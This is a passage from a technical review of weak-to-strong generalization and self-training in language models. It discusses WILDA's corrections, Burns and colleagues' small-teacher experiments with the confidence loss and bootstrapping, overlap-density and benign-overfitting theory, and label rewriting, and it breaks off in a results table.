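The third measurement used test inputs that the student had not trained on. For each one, Jukić and Šnajder found the nearest training input with a correct pseudo-label, measuring distance between the model's final hidden states. They rescaled the distances from 0 to 1 and divided the test inputs into ten bins. In each bin, they counted how often the student corrected a wrong prediction and how often it corrupted a right one.

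Corrections became rarer with distance from correct pseudo-labels (correlation −0.968), while corruptions became more common. The pattern was similar but weaker when the test inputs came from a different dataset (correlation −0.916). In their conference slides, Jukić and Šnajder interpret the fall in corrections as coverage expansion.

The size of these correlations depends heavily on whether the calculation used individual inputs or the averages of the ten bins. The conference paper calls them point-biserial, which normally means a correlation between a number and a yes-or-no outcome, here the distance of each input and whether the student corrected it. Jukić's doctoral thesis, *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*, calls them Pearson correlations and describes the bins. Neither version states whether the calculation used inputs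 or averages.

The correlation of −0.968 seems much more likely to be over bin averages than over individual inputs. Suppose the correction rate falls in a straight line from 80% at distance 0 to 0% at distance 1, with inputs spread evenly over that range. The correlation over the ten bin averages is then −1, but over individual inputs it is only about −0.47. A value of −0.968 over individual inputs would mean that distance almost perfectly predicted which ones the student corrected.

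If each correlation is computed from ten points, the 95% interval is roughly −0.87 to −0.99 for the first and −0.68 to −0.98 for the second. The downward trend is clear in both cases, but the figures do not show that it is weaker outside the training domain. They also give little information about how well distance predicts what happens to a particular input.

The choice of representation also matters, because a language model computes its answer from its final hidden state, so distance there is closely tied to the answer. Inputs that are easy for the student probably end up near the training inputs that are also easy for it, with confusing inputs further away. Distance may therefore partly measure the student's confidence, and most classifiers are more accurate when they are confident. Measuring distance in the original model, or in a separate embedding, would reduce this problem.

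Unusual inputs would remain a problem in any representation. An oddly worded sentence is far from most training inputs and also hard to classify, so corrections could become rarer with distance even if no correction spread from one input to another. The theory also requires links between inputs of the same class, but the reported distance is to the nearest correctly labelled input, apparently of any class.

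"Coverage expansion" is also a questionable name for this result. WILDA's teacher never abstains, so the uncovered set is empty, and a student that beats the teacher on the test inputs is correcting the teacher's errors. Correcting errors on inputs outside the training sample is ordinary generalisation.

### Results on related tasks

Jukić and Šnajder trained students on one dataset and tested them on another of a similar kind, pairing RTE with QNLI and MRPC with QQP. The scores below are for Llama 3 with sixteen demonstrations from the training dataset.

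| Trained on → tested on | Prompted teacher | Student, fixed | Student, shuffled | Gain, shuffled | Gain when trained on the test task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI → RTE | 66.3 | 67.5 | 69.0 | 2.7 | 10.9 |
| RTE → QNLI | 69.6 | 70.5 | 71.3 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| QQP → MRPC | 66.5 | 68.5 | 69.0 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| MRPC → QQP | 62.2 | 64.4 | 66.4 | 4.2 | 3.1 |

(The prompted teacher here has demonstrations from the training dataset in its prompt and answers questions from the test dataset.)

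The shuffled student beat ordinary prompting on all four pairs. It also did so on all four with Phi 3 and with Llama 2, by 1.9 to 5.0 points. The improvement therefore extends beyond the dataset that supplied the training inputs.

The domain matters most on RTE. The student gained 10.9 points there after training on RTE inputs, but only 2.7 after training on QNLI. On the other three tasks the difference is much smaller, and on QQP the student gained more from training on the other dataset. About eight points of the gain on RTE seem to come from RTE's own inputs or demonstrations. The experiment changed both together, so it doesn't show which one is responsible.

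The student's score also fell more than the teacher's when the dataset changed. On RTE, switching to QNLI demonstrations lowered the teacher's score by 8.8 points and the student's by 17.0. The student lost more on QNLI and MRPC too, though slightly less on QQP. It still scored higher than the teacher, but much of what it had learned was specific to the original task.

These gains are hard to attribute to chains of paraphrases, because a question-sentence pair from QNLI is rarely a paraphrase of anything in RTE. The student seems more likely to have learned something general that helped on both tasks, such as how to compare two texts more consistently.

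### Averaging, bias and full probabilities

Averaging over demonstration orders cannot be the whole explanation, because the fixed student learns from a single order and still raises the RTE score from 75.1 to 83.4.

The resampled student can average over the choice of demonstrations as well as their order, so it should do best if averaging is the main cause. With Llama 3, its mean score over the nine tasks was 75.0, the same as the fixed student's and below the shuffled student's 76.6. The prompted teacher scored 71.5. The comparison is imperfect because changing the demonstrations also makes the training targets less consistent, and ten draws may be too few to average out the inconsistency.

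Lu and colleagues found that label bias is closely related to the order of the examples. Suppose that, with one order, a teacher gives true statements an 80% probability of "True" and false statements a 60% probability, so it labels everything "True". With another order, the figures are 40% and 10%, so it labels everything "False". On a balanced test, each order scores 50%. Averaging the probabilities across the two orders gives 60% for true statements and 35% for false ones, so every label is correct.

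A shuffled student could learn this average and lose most of the bias. A fixed student with the first order would have to learn 80% and 60%, and would copy the bias if it fitted those targets well. The bias should be easy to copy because it pushes every answer the same way. Removing label bias may therefore explain some of the difference between the shuffled and fixed students, but it is a less natural explanation for the fixed student's gains.

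The teacher's full probabilities offer a better explanation of that gain. A student trained only on the teacher's top answers gives a low-confidence mistake as much weight as a high-confidence correct answer. Suppose three similar inputs all have the correct label "True", and the teacher gives "True" a probability of 45% on two of them and 95% on the third. Two of the three top answers are wrong, so a student that treats the inputs alike would learn "False". But the average probability of "True" is about 62%, so a student trained on the probabilities would get all three right.

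This explanation only works if the teacher is usually less confident when it is wrong. It also depends on the student treating similar inputs alike, so it is more a version of the neighbour argument than a rival to it. It would also explain why the student gained more than the teacher from extra demonstrations. Jukić and Šnajder did not train a student on the teacher's top answers alone, so we don't know how much the probabilities contributed.

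### A student limited by its data

Another possibility is that the student improves because it sees too few pseudo-labels to copy its teacher completely. Zeinalpour and Najafi (September 2026) proved in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that this can happen in linear regression, even when student and teacher have the same capacity and training rule. Their paper is the closest theoretical match to a model that teaches itself.

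In their model, the teacher learns a weight for each of $p$ input directions from $n$ noisy labelled examples, where $n$ is less than $p$. Many sets of weights fit the examples exactly, and the training rule picks the smallest. The student then applies the same rule to $m$ new inputs that the teacher has labelled. Neither stage stops early or adds a penalty for large weights. If $\hat\beta_T$ and $\hat\beta_S$ are the two sets of weights,

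$$\hat\beta_S = P\,\hat\beta_T,$$

where $P$ is the projection onto the directions that the student's inputs span. With $m \ge p$, these inputs span every direction and the student is an exact copy. With fewer, the student keeps part of the teacher's weights and sets the rest to zero.

In an example with two features, the first has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the correct weight on each is 1. Because of noise, the teacher has learned a weight of 1 on the first and 3 on the second, so its mean squared error is $2^2 \times 0.01 = 0.04$. The student sees one input, which is non-zero only in the first feature. It learns the first weight and leaves the second at zero, for an error of $1^2 \times 0.01 = 0.01$. The student does better because it never learned the teacher's inaccurate second weight. If that weight had been 1.5, the teacher's error would have been only 0.0025,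 and the student would have done worse.

With random inputs, the filtering is less clean than this. On average, the student keeps a larger share of the teacher's weights in directions where inputs vary more, but it always keeps some of the error and loses some of the signal. If inputs vary equally in all directions, it keeps the same average share $m/p$ of both, and Zeinalpour and Najafi show that no gain is possible. They therefore study inputs whose variance in direction $i$ is $i^{-\alpha}$, so a larger $\alpha$ concentrates the variation in fewer directions.

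Simulations to check the theory used 400 directions and 200 labelled examples. With $\alpha = 1.8$ and a noise variance of 0.5, the student was worse than the teacher below about 17 pseudo-labels and better above that, though its advantage shrank towards zero as the number of pseudo-labels approached 400. With $\alpha = 2.2$ and a noise variance of 2, the student was better with one or two pseudo-labels, worse from about 3 to 29, and better again beyond that.

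In a second model, the student and teacher each have their own random features, and the student gains only if it has more features than the teacher. The filtering then comes from whichever is scarcer, the student's features or its pseudo-labels. So the equal-capacity result depends on the student and teacher sharing a representation. WILDA's student and teacher share their base weights, but only the teacher receives the demonstrations.

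The theory may apply to WILDA by analogy. Llama 3's adapter has about 21 million weights and learns from a hundred inputs, too few to determine them all. The student starts as the bare model, so it may adopt the teacher's behaviour where the inputs constrain it strongly and stay close to the bare model elsewhere. However, the theory concerns linear models, and Zeinalpour and Najafi ran no experiments on language models. They cite Busbridge and colleagues (2025) as finding that gains in trained language models eventually fade as the number of teacher-labelled examples grows.

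WILDA's results show no such decline. On RTE, the student scored 86.0 with 100 unlabelled inputs, 86.2 with 200 and 86.9 with 500. Its average over the seven GLUE tasks rose from 78.8 to 79.5 and then 80.3. This does not refute the bottleneck explanation, because 500 inputs may still be far too few for a complete copy. The theory's most distinctive prediction, that more pseudo-labels eventually hurt, therefore remains untested here.

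Limited training could have a similar effect to limited data. WILDA stops after ten epochs and uses dropout, which randomly disables part of the adapter during training. Either could prevent the student from fitting all the teacher's mistakes. Zeinalpour and Najafi note that Medvedev and colleagues (2025) obtained a gain from early stopping alone in the same random-feature model. On the training inputs, WILDA's corrections were still rising or had levelled off by the tenth epoch, so there is no sign that the student had begun to fit those mistakes.

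### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Several of these explanations could be true together, so a useful experiment would change one feature of the training at a time.

| Experiment | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| Average the prompted teacher's probabilities over ten orders | If this matches the shuffled student, averaging is enough to explain its score |
| Adjust the prompted teacher's decision threshold to remove its preference for one label | Any gain shows how much of the teacher's error was label bias |
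| Train the fixed student on top answers instead of probabilities | A smaller gain would show that the teacher's confidence carries useful information |
| Use QNLI demonstrations to label RTE inputs, then train on those labels | A large gain on RTE would show that the inputs matter more than the demonstrations |
| Train on many thousands of inputs until the loss stops falling | A shrinking gain would support the bottleneck or early-stopping explanation |

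The last experiment would need two versions to distinguish between its two explanations. With a hundred inputs and much longer training, the gain should shrink if early stopping explains it, but could survive if the bottleneck does.

Testing whether corrections spread between neighbouring inputs requires changing some of those inputs. An experimenter could pick test inputs that the student corrected, find their closest training inputs in the original model's representation, and train again with those training inputs removed or their labels reversed. Removing an equal number of distant inputs would be the control. If the corrections disappear only when the close inputs change, the close inputs caused them. Each adapter trains on a hundred inputs, so repeating the experiment would take little compute.

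## Small language models teaching larger ones

Unlike WILDA's student, a large model that learns from a small one may have a good deal of knowledge that its teacher lacks. Burns and colleagues studied this case in 2023, using models with the same general architecture and pre-training data as GPT-4. The largest model used about ten million times as much pre-training compute as the smallest.

A small model, fine-tuned on correct labels for half of the training data, served as the teacher. It labelled the other half, and a larger model trained only on those labels.

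### Results on three kinds of task

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted to yes-or-no questions. In the chess puzzles, the model receives the moves so far and predicts the best next one. In reward modelling, it receives two replies to a ChatGPT user and predicts which one a human rater preferred. Developers use such a model to score a chatbot's answers during training.

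| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks (median) | Above 0.2 even for very wide gaps, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, above 0.4 for some narrow gaps | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | PGR changes little |

Students beat their teachers in nearly every pairing, but the chess and reward-modelling gains were often small. Some chess students performed worse after fine-tuning on a very weak teacher's labels than with no fine-tuning. Preference data has remained difficult. In Anthropic's later project, two researchers working by hand reached a score of 0.23 with a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters teaching one of 4 billion.

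The result on language tasks also holds for models from developers other than OpenAI. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found consistent gains on 21 language datasets when Qwen1.5 0.5B taught Llama 3 8B.

### Letting the student back its own answers

Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards the teacher's answer even when the student has good reason to disagree. Burns and colleagues' main remedy, the auxiliary confidence loss, replaces part of the teacher's label with the student's own answer. Let $f(x)$ be the student's probability of "yes" and $f_w(x)$ the teacher's. The student's rounded answer $\hat f_t(x)$ is 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. With the target written first in each cross-entropy, the loss is

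$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{CE}}\big(f_w(x), f(x)\big) + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{CE}}\big(\hat f_t(x), f(x)\big).$$

Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, this is the same as training on the single target $(1-\alpha)f_w(x) + \alpha\hat f_t(x)$. Suppose the teacher assigns "yes" a probability of 30% and the student assigns it 80%. Plain fine-tuning would pull the student down towards 30%. With a threshold of one half, the student's 80% is hardened to 1, so with $\alpha = 0.75$ the target is $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1$, or 82.5%, and the student's answer stays "yes".

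The same rule also strengthens the student's mistakes, so timing matters. Burns and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from zero over the first fifth of training, so that the student could first learn the task from the teacher. It reached a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They also set the threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes", which stops the student from drifting towards the same answer for every question. This relies on knowing that the classes are balanced and is practical only for questions with few possible answers.

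The confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the smallest teacher was paired with the largest student. When teacher and student were close in size, it often gave no benefit or did slight harm, as one would expect if the student's own answers are little better than the teacher's. The effect seems weaker in open models. EleutherAI tried several changes to the training, and only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

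### Smaller steps and better preparation

In chess, PGR was high only when the gap between the two models was narrow, so Burns and colleagues tried crossing a wide gap in several steps. In this method, called bootstrapping, the smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels new data for the next, and so on. They used two intermediate models, with a new set of 50,000 puzzles for each step.

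Suppose the teacher solves 20% of the puzzles and the three larger models have ceilings of 40%, 60% and 80%. If each model teaches the next and each step recovers half the gap between the teacher's score and the student's ceiling, the students reach 30%, 45% and 62.5%. If the original teacher instead teaches the largest model directly, with a PGR of 0.1, that model reaches only 26%.

Bootstrapping improved the chess results, especially for the largest students, but it gave only small gains on language tasks and none in reward modelling. By the same arithmetic it should help in all three, because even a single jump that recovered half the gap would reach only 50%. But the arithmetic leaves out the mistakes that an intermediate model probably picks up from weak labels and passes on, and these may be the ones that larger models also find hard to correct.

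Preparation helped more in reward modelling. Before the student saw any weak labels, Burns and colleagues trained it to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without telling it which replies people preferred. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model had the same preparation. They suggest that this training makes the relevant concept more prominent in the model's representation. Some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the student may also have picked up information that a weak supervisor could not supply.

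### Overfitting to weak labels

When the gap between teacher and student was wide, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell. In reward modelling, the fall began well before the end of the first pass through the data. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it could not have been memorising individual labels and was instead learning mistakes that the teacher makes regularly.

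Using correct labels to stop training at its best point would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on language tasks, but a real weak supervisor could not do this. Stopping when agreement with the weak labels peaked recovered only about a third of the 15 points. The confidence loss reduced the problem. On language tasks with a wide gap between teacher and student, stopping by correct labels instead of weak ones gained 15 points with plain fine-tuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

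Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller students, although they had more capacity to fit those mistakes. This agrees with the idea that a student's representation makes some labellings easier to learn than others. It also supports the view that, when applying Lang and colleagues' theory to large models, we should count only the classifiers that training actually produces.

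Another test by Burns and colleagues is less favourable to that theory. They had the student rephrase its inputs and penalised it for answering the two versions differently, which should increase robustness, but they found no improvement on a selection of language datasets. The students may already have been consistent, or the rephrasings may not have linked the teacher's mistakes to correctly labelled inputs. LoRA, dropout and stronger penalties on large weights did not help either, although Burns and colleagues did not tune these methods fully.

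### Weak labels in the prompt

A large model can also learn from a small teacher without fine-tuning. On seven language tasks, Burns and colleagues prompted the student with five demonstrations labelled by the teacher. Accuracy was lower than with correct labels but improved with better teachers. Small students did poorly. For the largest students, prompting matched or beat plain fine-tuning on weak labels, though fine-tuning with the confidence loss usually did better.

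Five labels in a prompt can work as well as fine-tuning on far more. The labels seem mainly to identify the task, which the large model then performs using what it has already learned. Five examples also contain too little information for the large model to learn the small model's regular mistakes. But if the small model is 60% accurate, two of the five labels will be wrong on average, and an unlucky draw could contain more errors.

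Burns and colleagues warn that the comparison may make prompting look better than it is. They conjecture that prompting benefits more than fine-tuning when tasks have already appeared in pre-training, as many of these probably had in some form.

### How easily the student can copy

Two teachers with the same accuracy can produce very different students. Burns and colleagues showed this with linear classifiers on science questions. When the teacher used a subset of the student's own features, the student could reproduce the teacher's answers and improved little on them. When they instead introduced the same number of errors at random, the student became much more accurate than the labels. They then added random errors to the labels of a teacher that used 300 of the student's features. The student recovered to about that teacher's original accuracy, so training had removed the random errors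 and kept the systematic ones.

In the most extreme test, they edited every question to include a sentence stating the teacher's answer, so copying it required no understanding of the question. Compared with the original tasks, the average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

This test relates to one of two differences that Burns and colleagues see between their experiments and human supervision of a more capable model. A future model trained on vast amounts of human writing may predict human judgements very well, including the wrong ones. The large models in the study had no comparable training in predicting small models' mistakes, so the experiments may make weak supervision look more effective than it would be when people supervise.

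The other difference is that people who could do these tasks wrote much of the pre-training text. That text might contain no examples of a model's superhuman abilities, which could make them harder to draw out. As a partial check, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to label images for a student built on DINO, a vision model pre-trained without labels. The student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 0.42. A student can therefore outperform its teacher without prior exposure to the labels, at least when it has learned good visual features in another way.

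### Inputs with easy and hard patterns

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) explains how a teacher that cannot recognise sarcasm can still help a student learn about it. For example, the teacher may correctly label a sarcastic review negative because it calls the film "horrible". The student can recognise the sarcasm as well, so it can learn from the label what sarcasm implies about sentiment. It can then classify sarcastic reviews that contain no such easy clue.

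The overlap density is the share of inputs that contain both easy and hard patterns. Shin and colleagues assume that each input splits into an easy part and a hard part and that the teacher's answer ignores the hard part. The teacher's error rate is therefore much higher on inputs with only a hard pattern. On this account, only inputs with both patterns can be used to learn the hard one, however large the dataset is. Oh and colleagues divide the data similarly in their theory of image networks, where every linear teacher is right exactly half the time on inputs with only a hard pattern.

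Shin and colleagues adapt Lang and colleagues' theorem by requiring expansion between correctly labelled overlapping inputs and wrongly labelled hard-only ones. Let $H_i$ be the hard-only inputs of class $i$ and $\varepsilon_2$ the teacher's error rate on them. Among the overlapping inputs that the teacher labels correctly, let $d$ be the share on which the student disagrees with it and $r$ the share on which the student is not robust. If the student also agrees with the teacher on enough of the overlapping inputs, then

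$$\text{err}(f, y \mid H_i) \le \text{err}(f, \tilde y \mid H_i) + \varepsilon_2 - 2c\,\varepsilon_2(1 - d - r).$$

Suppose the teacher is wrong on half of the hard-only inputs, $c$ is 0.8, and $d$ and $r$ are each 5%. If the student disagrees with the teacher on 45% of the hard-only inputs, its error is at most $0.45 + 0.5 - 0.72$, or 23%.

Real inputs are not labelled with the patterns they contain, so Shin and colleagues had to estimate them. They treated inputs on which the teacher had low confidence as hard-only. Among the rest, they counted an input as overlapping if its embedding was similar enough to a hard-only input's. They then trained linear classifiers on Llama 3 8B's representations, using labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B, and varied the share of overlapping inputs from 0 to 100%.

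Across 19 language datasets, accuracy generally rose with the share of overlap, though the pattern varied. Students could do worse than the teacher when overlap was scarce or hard to detect. They roughly matched the teacher with moderate overlap and approached the ceiling with plenty of it.

Increasing the share of overlapping inputs probably also reduces the number of wrong labels, because the experiment puts low-confidence inputs in the non-overlapping group. Burns and colleagues found that selecting confident labels helped when the labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping at 70–80%, so cleaner labels may not explain the whole effect. A better test would compare overlapping inputs with easy-only ones at the same label accuracy. In Shin and colleagues' simulation, where they knew the patterns, adding overlapping inputs improved accuracy mainly on hard-only inputs. This confirms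 that the mechanism can work, though they built its assumptions into the data.

### Errors outside the student's main features

A student may also fail to copy a mistake because its representation has little room for it. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe each model by the main directions of its internal representation. In one of their examples, each model has a single main direction. Let $y$ be the list of correct labels, scaled to length 1, and $\zeta$ an unrelated list of the same length. The student's main direction is $y$ itself, while the teacher's is

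$$q = \sqrt{\eta}\,y + \sqrt{1-\eta}\,\zeta.$$

If a model can fit labels only along its main direction, the teacher's answers are the projection of $y$ onto $q$, which is $\eta y + \sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}\,\zeta$ and has a squared error of $1-\eta$. The student projects those answers onto $y$. This removes $\zeta$ and leaves $\eta y$, which has a squared error of $(1-\eta)^2$. With $\eta = 0.8$, the error falls from 0.20 to 0.04.

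A student with the same direction as the teacher would reproduce the teacher's answers exactly. A student with as much noise as the teacher, but of a different kind, would have an error of about 0.23, slightly worse than the teacher's. To do better than the teacher in this example, the student must therefore make different mistakes and also have a representation that follows the correct labels more closely.

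*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) proves a more extreme result for a student that could copy its teacher perfectly. "Benign overfitting" means fitting every training label, including the wrong ones, while still being accurate on new inputs. In the paper's setup, the correct label is the sign of one feature among many. The teacher and student are both linear classifiers that fit their training labels exactly with the smallest possible weights. The student has all the teacher's features, but its representation gives more prominence to the one that determines the correct label.

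The teacher learns from $n$ correct labels and the student from a larger number of pseudo-labels. In some settings, as $n$ grows, the teacher's accuracy approaches 50%, no better than guessing, while the student's approaches 100%. With too few pseudo-labels, the student's accuracy also approaches 50%. In some settings the student would fail if it trained on the teacher's $n$ correct labels, so a large number of very poor labels can be more useful than a few correct ones.

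The proof tracks how much of the signal survives. The student's score on a new input has the form $A x_* + B g$, where $x_*$ is the feature that decides the label and $g$ is unrelated noise. Its accuracy is

$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi \arctan\!\left(\frac{A}{B}\right).$$

A ratio of 0.1 gives an accuracy of about 53%. Suppose a teacher has this ratio, and the deciding feature is ten times as large in the student's representation as the features that carry the teacher's noise. In a single small training step from zero, the deciding feature gains a tenfold advantage in its learned weight, and it gains another when that weight multiplies the feature on a new input. The ratio rises to 10 and the accuracy to about 97%. This simplified calculation ignores sampling noise, and that noise is why the student needs so many pseudo-labels.

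The accuracy of real students rises gradually rather than jumping from guessing to near-perfect, as Wu and Sahai found in their simulations with 50 correct labels. Wu and Sahai also expect a student trained by gradient descent to start imitating its teacher once the pseudo-labels far outnumber the features.

### What pre-training supplies

These accounts assume that the student already has good features. Two papers from May 2026 examine how pre-training provides them.

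*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a task whose correct answer depends on one direction $v_*$ in $d$-dimensional space. The dependence has no overall linear or quadratic trend, so a student starting in a random direction gets almost no useful signal. It makes no progress, even with correct labels, if the number of examples grows only in proportion to $d$.

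They model pre-training as finding the direction in which unlabelled data vary most. If this is close enough to $v_*$, the student starts in a region where training pulls it towards $v_*$ despite the teacher's errors. After $T$ steps, and ignoring a term that vanishes as $d$ grows, the student's direction $w_T$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|w_T - v_*\|^2 \le a_T D_0 + (1-a_T)D_\infty, \qquad D_\infty = \frac{7\delta G}{\mu} + \frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}.$$

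$D_0$ is the squared distance at the edge of the region, and the weight $a_T$ shrinks as training continues. In $D_\infty$, $\mu$ is the strength of the pull, $\phi$ the teacher's bias, $\delta$ the step size and $G$ a limit on the noise in each step. The bound therefore falls at first and then levels off at a value that depends on the teacher's bias.

This bound can prove that the student beats the teacher only if the teacher's direction is outside the region. If the teacher's direction is inside, the same inequalities place it within $\phi^2/\mu^2$ of $v_*$ in squared distance, which is below the student's limit. The region that Yao and colleagues can guarantee is small, extending 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from $v_*$ across their three examples, though in simulations the region reached about 50 degrees.

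They also tested saved versions of larger models as students, using 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B from throughout pre-training. The teachers, models of about a billion parameters, labelled whether replies were helpful or harmless. The earliest students failed to beat their teachers. Later ones succeeded, and their accuracy then levelled off and fluctuated. Roughly the first 15 Pythia versions typically failed, but these cover only about the first 3% of pre-training because Pythia's early versions are closely spaced.

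For Pythia on the harmlessness data, the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on correct labels explained about 90% of the variation in the weakly supervised student's accuracy. The students were also linear classifiers on frozen representations, so the two measurements are closely related. A student from early in pre-training may have failed simply because it would have been less accurate than the teacher even with correct labels. The experiment shows that pre-training is necessary here, but it gives less support to the mechanism in the theorem.

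*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) assumes that the student has less complete knowledge. The student is a two-layer network with groups of neurons for different tasks. Pre-training has identified the $s$-dimensional subspace that contains the target task's feature, but not the feature's direction. The teacher is a small network already nearly aligned with that direction. The student generates inputs mostly within the subspace and trains on a non-linear transformation of the teacher's scores.

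Up to logarithmic factors, the student finds the direction in about $s^{3/2}$ steps, a number that does not depend on the much larger input dimension $d$. In the simulation, $s$ was 128 and $d$ was 1,024. After 10,000 steps, the target neurons with a good enough start had an alignment of about 0.95 with the correct feature, and neurons for a related task had kept their alignment. With standard fine-tuning on the target task, the model had not fully learned the task after 20 million steps, and the related task's neurons had moved towards the target feature.

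The comparison favours the weakly supervised student, because its inputs came mostly from the relevant subspace, while standard fine-tuning used inputs from the whole space. Under the theorem, the student's alignment error also cannot fall below the teacher's. Awano and Suzuki count the student as stronger because it learns the target feature while keeping its other skills. They explain how a weak teacher can draw out latent knowledge, but not how the student corrects the teacher on the task being taught.

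### What carries over to a model that teaches itself

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a student that has knowledge its teacher lacks from one that uses existing knowledge more efficiently. Only the first requires a gap in capability. Averaging over demonstration orders, learning from full probabilities and filtering out noise with limited data are ways to use existing knowledge more efficiently, so they can help both WILDA's student and a large student with a small teacher.

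Overlap density depends on the gap between teacher and student, because the student must recognise patterns that the teacher cannot use. The gain in Xue and colleagues' example also depends on this gap, and disappears when the two models' representations are the same. Wu and Sahai similarly conclude that a student with the same features as its teacher can succeed only in settings where the teacher would also succeed.

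Wu and Sahai's result concerns whether a student can go from guessing to near-perfect accuracy. It does not contradict Zeinalpour and Najafi's result, which is a partial reduction in error when the student and teacher have equal capacity. WILDA's student also achieves a partial reduction on RTE, where its teacher starts well above chance.

Evidence on teachers of equal strength is mixed. EleutherAI reported generally negative results for its modifications, including strong-to-strong training, in which a strong model also supplies the labels. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that in pre-training, teachers the same size as their students improved every measure, at every student size. Smaller teachers improved accuracy on later tasks, but they made an 8-billion-parameter student worse at predicting text like its training data. These results are only indirect evidence about WILDA,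 because pre-training differs from learning a single task.

WILDA may also have a small weak-to-strong gap, because a prompt can fail to draw out information that the model represents. On those inputs, the prompted teacher would behave like a weaker model. An adapter might then learn to use the missing feature from inputs where the teacher was right for another reason, much as in the overlap account. One could look for this by checking whether WILDA's corrections fall on inputs where a linear classifier on the original model's representations already gives the right answer.

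The confidence loss would probably help less when a model teaches itself. It works best when the student is much more accurate than the teacher, but WILDA's student begins as the bare model, which is less accurate than the prompted teacher. Reinforcing the student's early answers would therefore strengthen its errors, so delaying the loss, as Burns and colleagues did, would matter even more.

The two kinds of teaching can also be combined. A small model could label a handful of demonstrations, a large model could use them in its prompt to answer many unlabelled inputs, and an adapter could then be trained on those answers as pseudo-labels. The large model's knowledge might correct some of the small model's errors, and training could then make the results depend less on which demonstrations were in the prompt. The adapter would still be trained on any mistakes left in the large model's answers.

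## Improving weak labels before training

One way to improve weak labels is to have a large model rewrite them, with some of the small teacher model's labels in its prompt. Other methods search for good labels without a teacher, or use the teacher's labels but discard those most likely to be wrong. These methods are all meant to remove errors before training, so that training relies less on the student to correct them.

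### Rewriting the labels with a stronger model

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, tried this by teaching a model to talk like a pirate. They instructed weak teacher models to answer as pirates. Asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, the teacher Falcon 7B answered in pirate style but wrongly named John Wayne. GPT-3.5, given several of the teacher's answers in its prompt but no instruction about pirates, answered in the same style and correctly named Paul Newman.

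The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose some inputs with the teacher's labels as demonstrations.
2. Put them in the strong model's prompt, followed by one of the remaining inputs.
3. Have the strong model write a new label for that input, and discard the teacher's.
4. Repeat this for the other inputs, then fine-tune the strong model on the new labels.

This is close to WILDA, except that the demonstrations carry a small model's labels instead of correct ones.

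Somerstep and colleagues explain it by treating a language model as a mixture of "concepts", or ways of answering. The demonstrations $S$ change the weight of each concept $k$:

$$P(y \mid S, x) = \sum_k p(y \mid x, k)\, p(k \mid S, x).$$

Suppose the pirate concept starts with a weight of 1%, and each demonstration is ten times as likely to come from a pirate as from an ordinary assistant. After two demonstrations the odds are about even, and after four they are about 100 to 1 in favour of the pirate. The mistake about John Wayne does not affect the odds if it is equally unlikely under both concepts. The strong model then generates the new labels from its own version of a pirate, which includes more knowledge about films.

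The method assumes that the target behaviour is one the strong model can already produce, or a weighted average of several. This is called the convex-hull assumption, because the convex hull of a set of points contains all their weighted averages. If three behaviours predict 2, 5 and 9 for an input, a correct answer of 6 is inside the hull and 12 is outside. The same weights also have to work for every input.

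In the mathematical version, concept $k$ answers with $\beta_k^\top x$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The teacher uses the right concept $k^*$ but has a biased vector $\beta^w$, or adds extra noise. A student that trains directly on a biased teacher's labels learns the biased vector. Pulling it back towards its original answers replaces some of the teacher's bias with some of the original model's, and no strength of pull removes both. With rewritten labels, the expected error is at most a constant times

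$$\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{n_{\text{re}}} + \sum_{k \neq k^*} \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_{k^*}}\, e^{-\rho\, n_{\text{ICL}}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{(\beta_{k^*}^\top \beta^w)^2}{36\,\sigma^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of input features, $n_{\text{re}}$ the number of rewritten labels, $n_{\text{ICL}}$ the number of demonstrations and $\alpha_k$ the original weight of concept $k$. The value of $\rho$ applies to a biased teacher. If the overlap between the teacher's vector and the correct vector halves, the prompt needs four times as many demonstrations to keep the second term the same.

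The proof also assumes that the teacher's vector has no overlap with any wrong concept, so the teacher's mistakes never make another concept look more likely. This may be optimistic for language models, which are trained on a lot of text by people who were confidently wrong. A prompt full of false answers could lead a model to give more of them.

The main comparison used GPT-4o-mini as the student and four small models as teachers. GPT-4o scored the answers to a hundred questions from each of two benchmarks, rating content and pirate style separately from 1 to 10.

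| Training labels | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval content | AlpacaEval style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by the strong model | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
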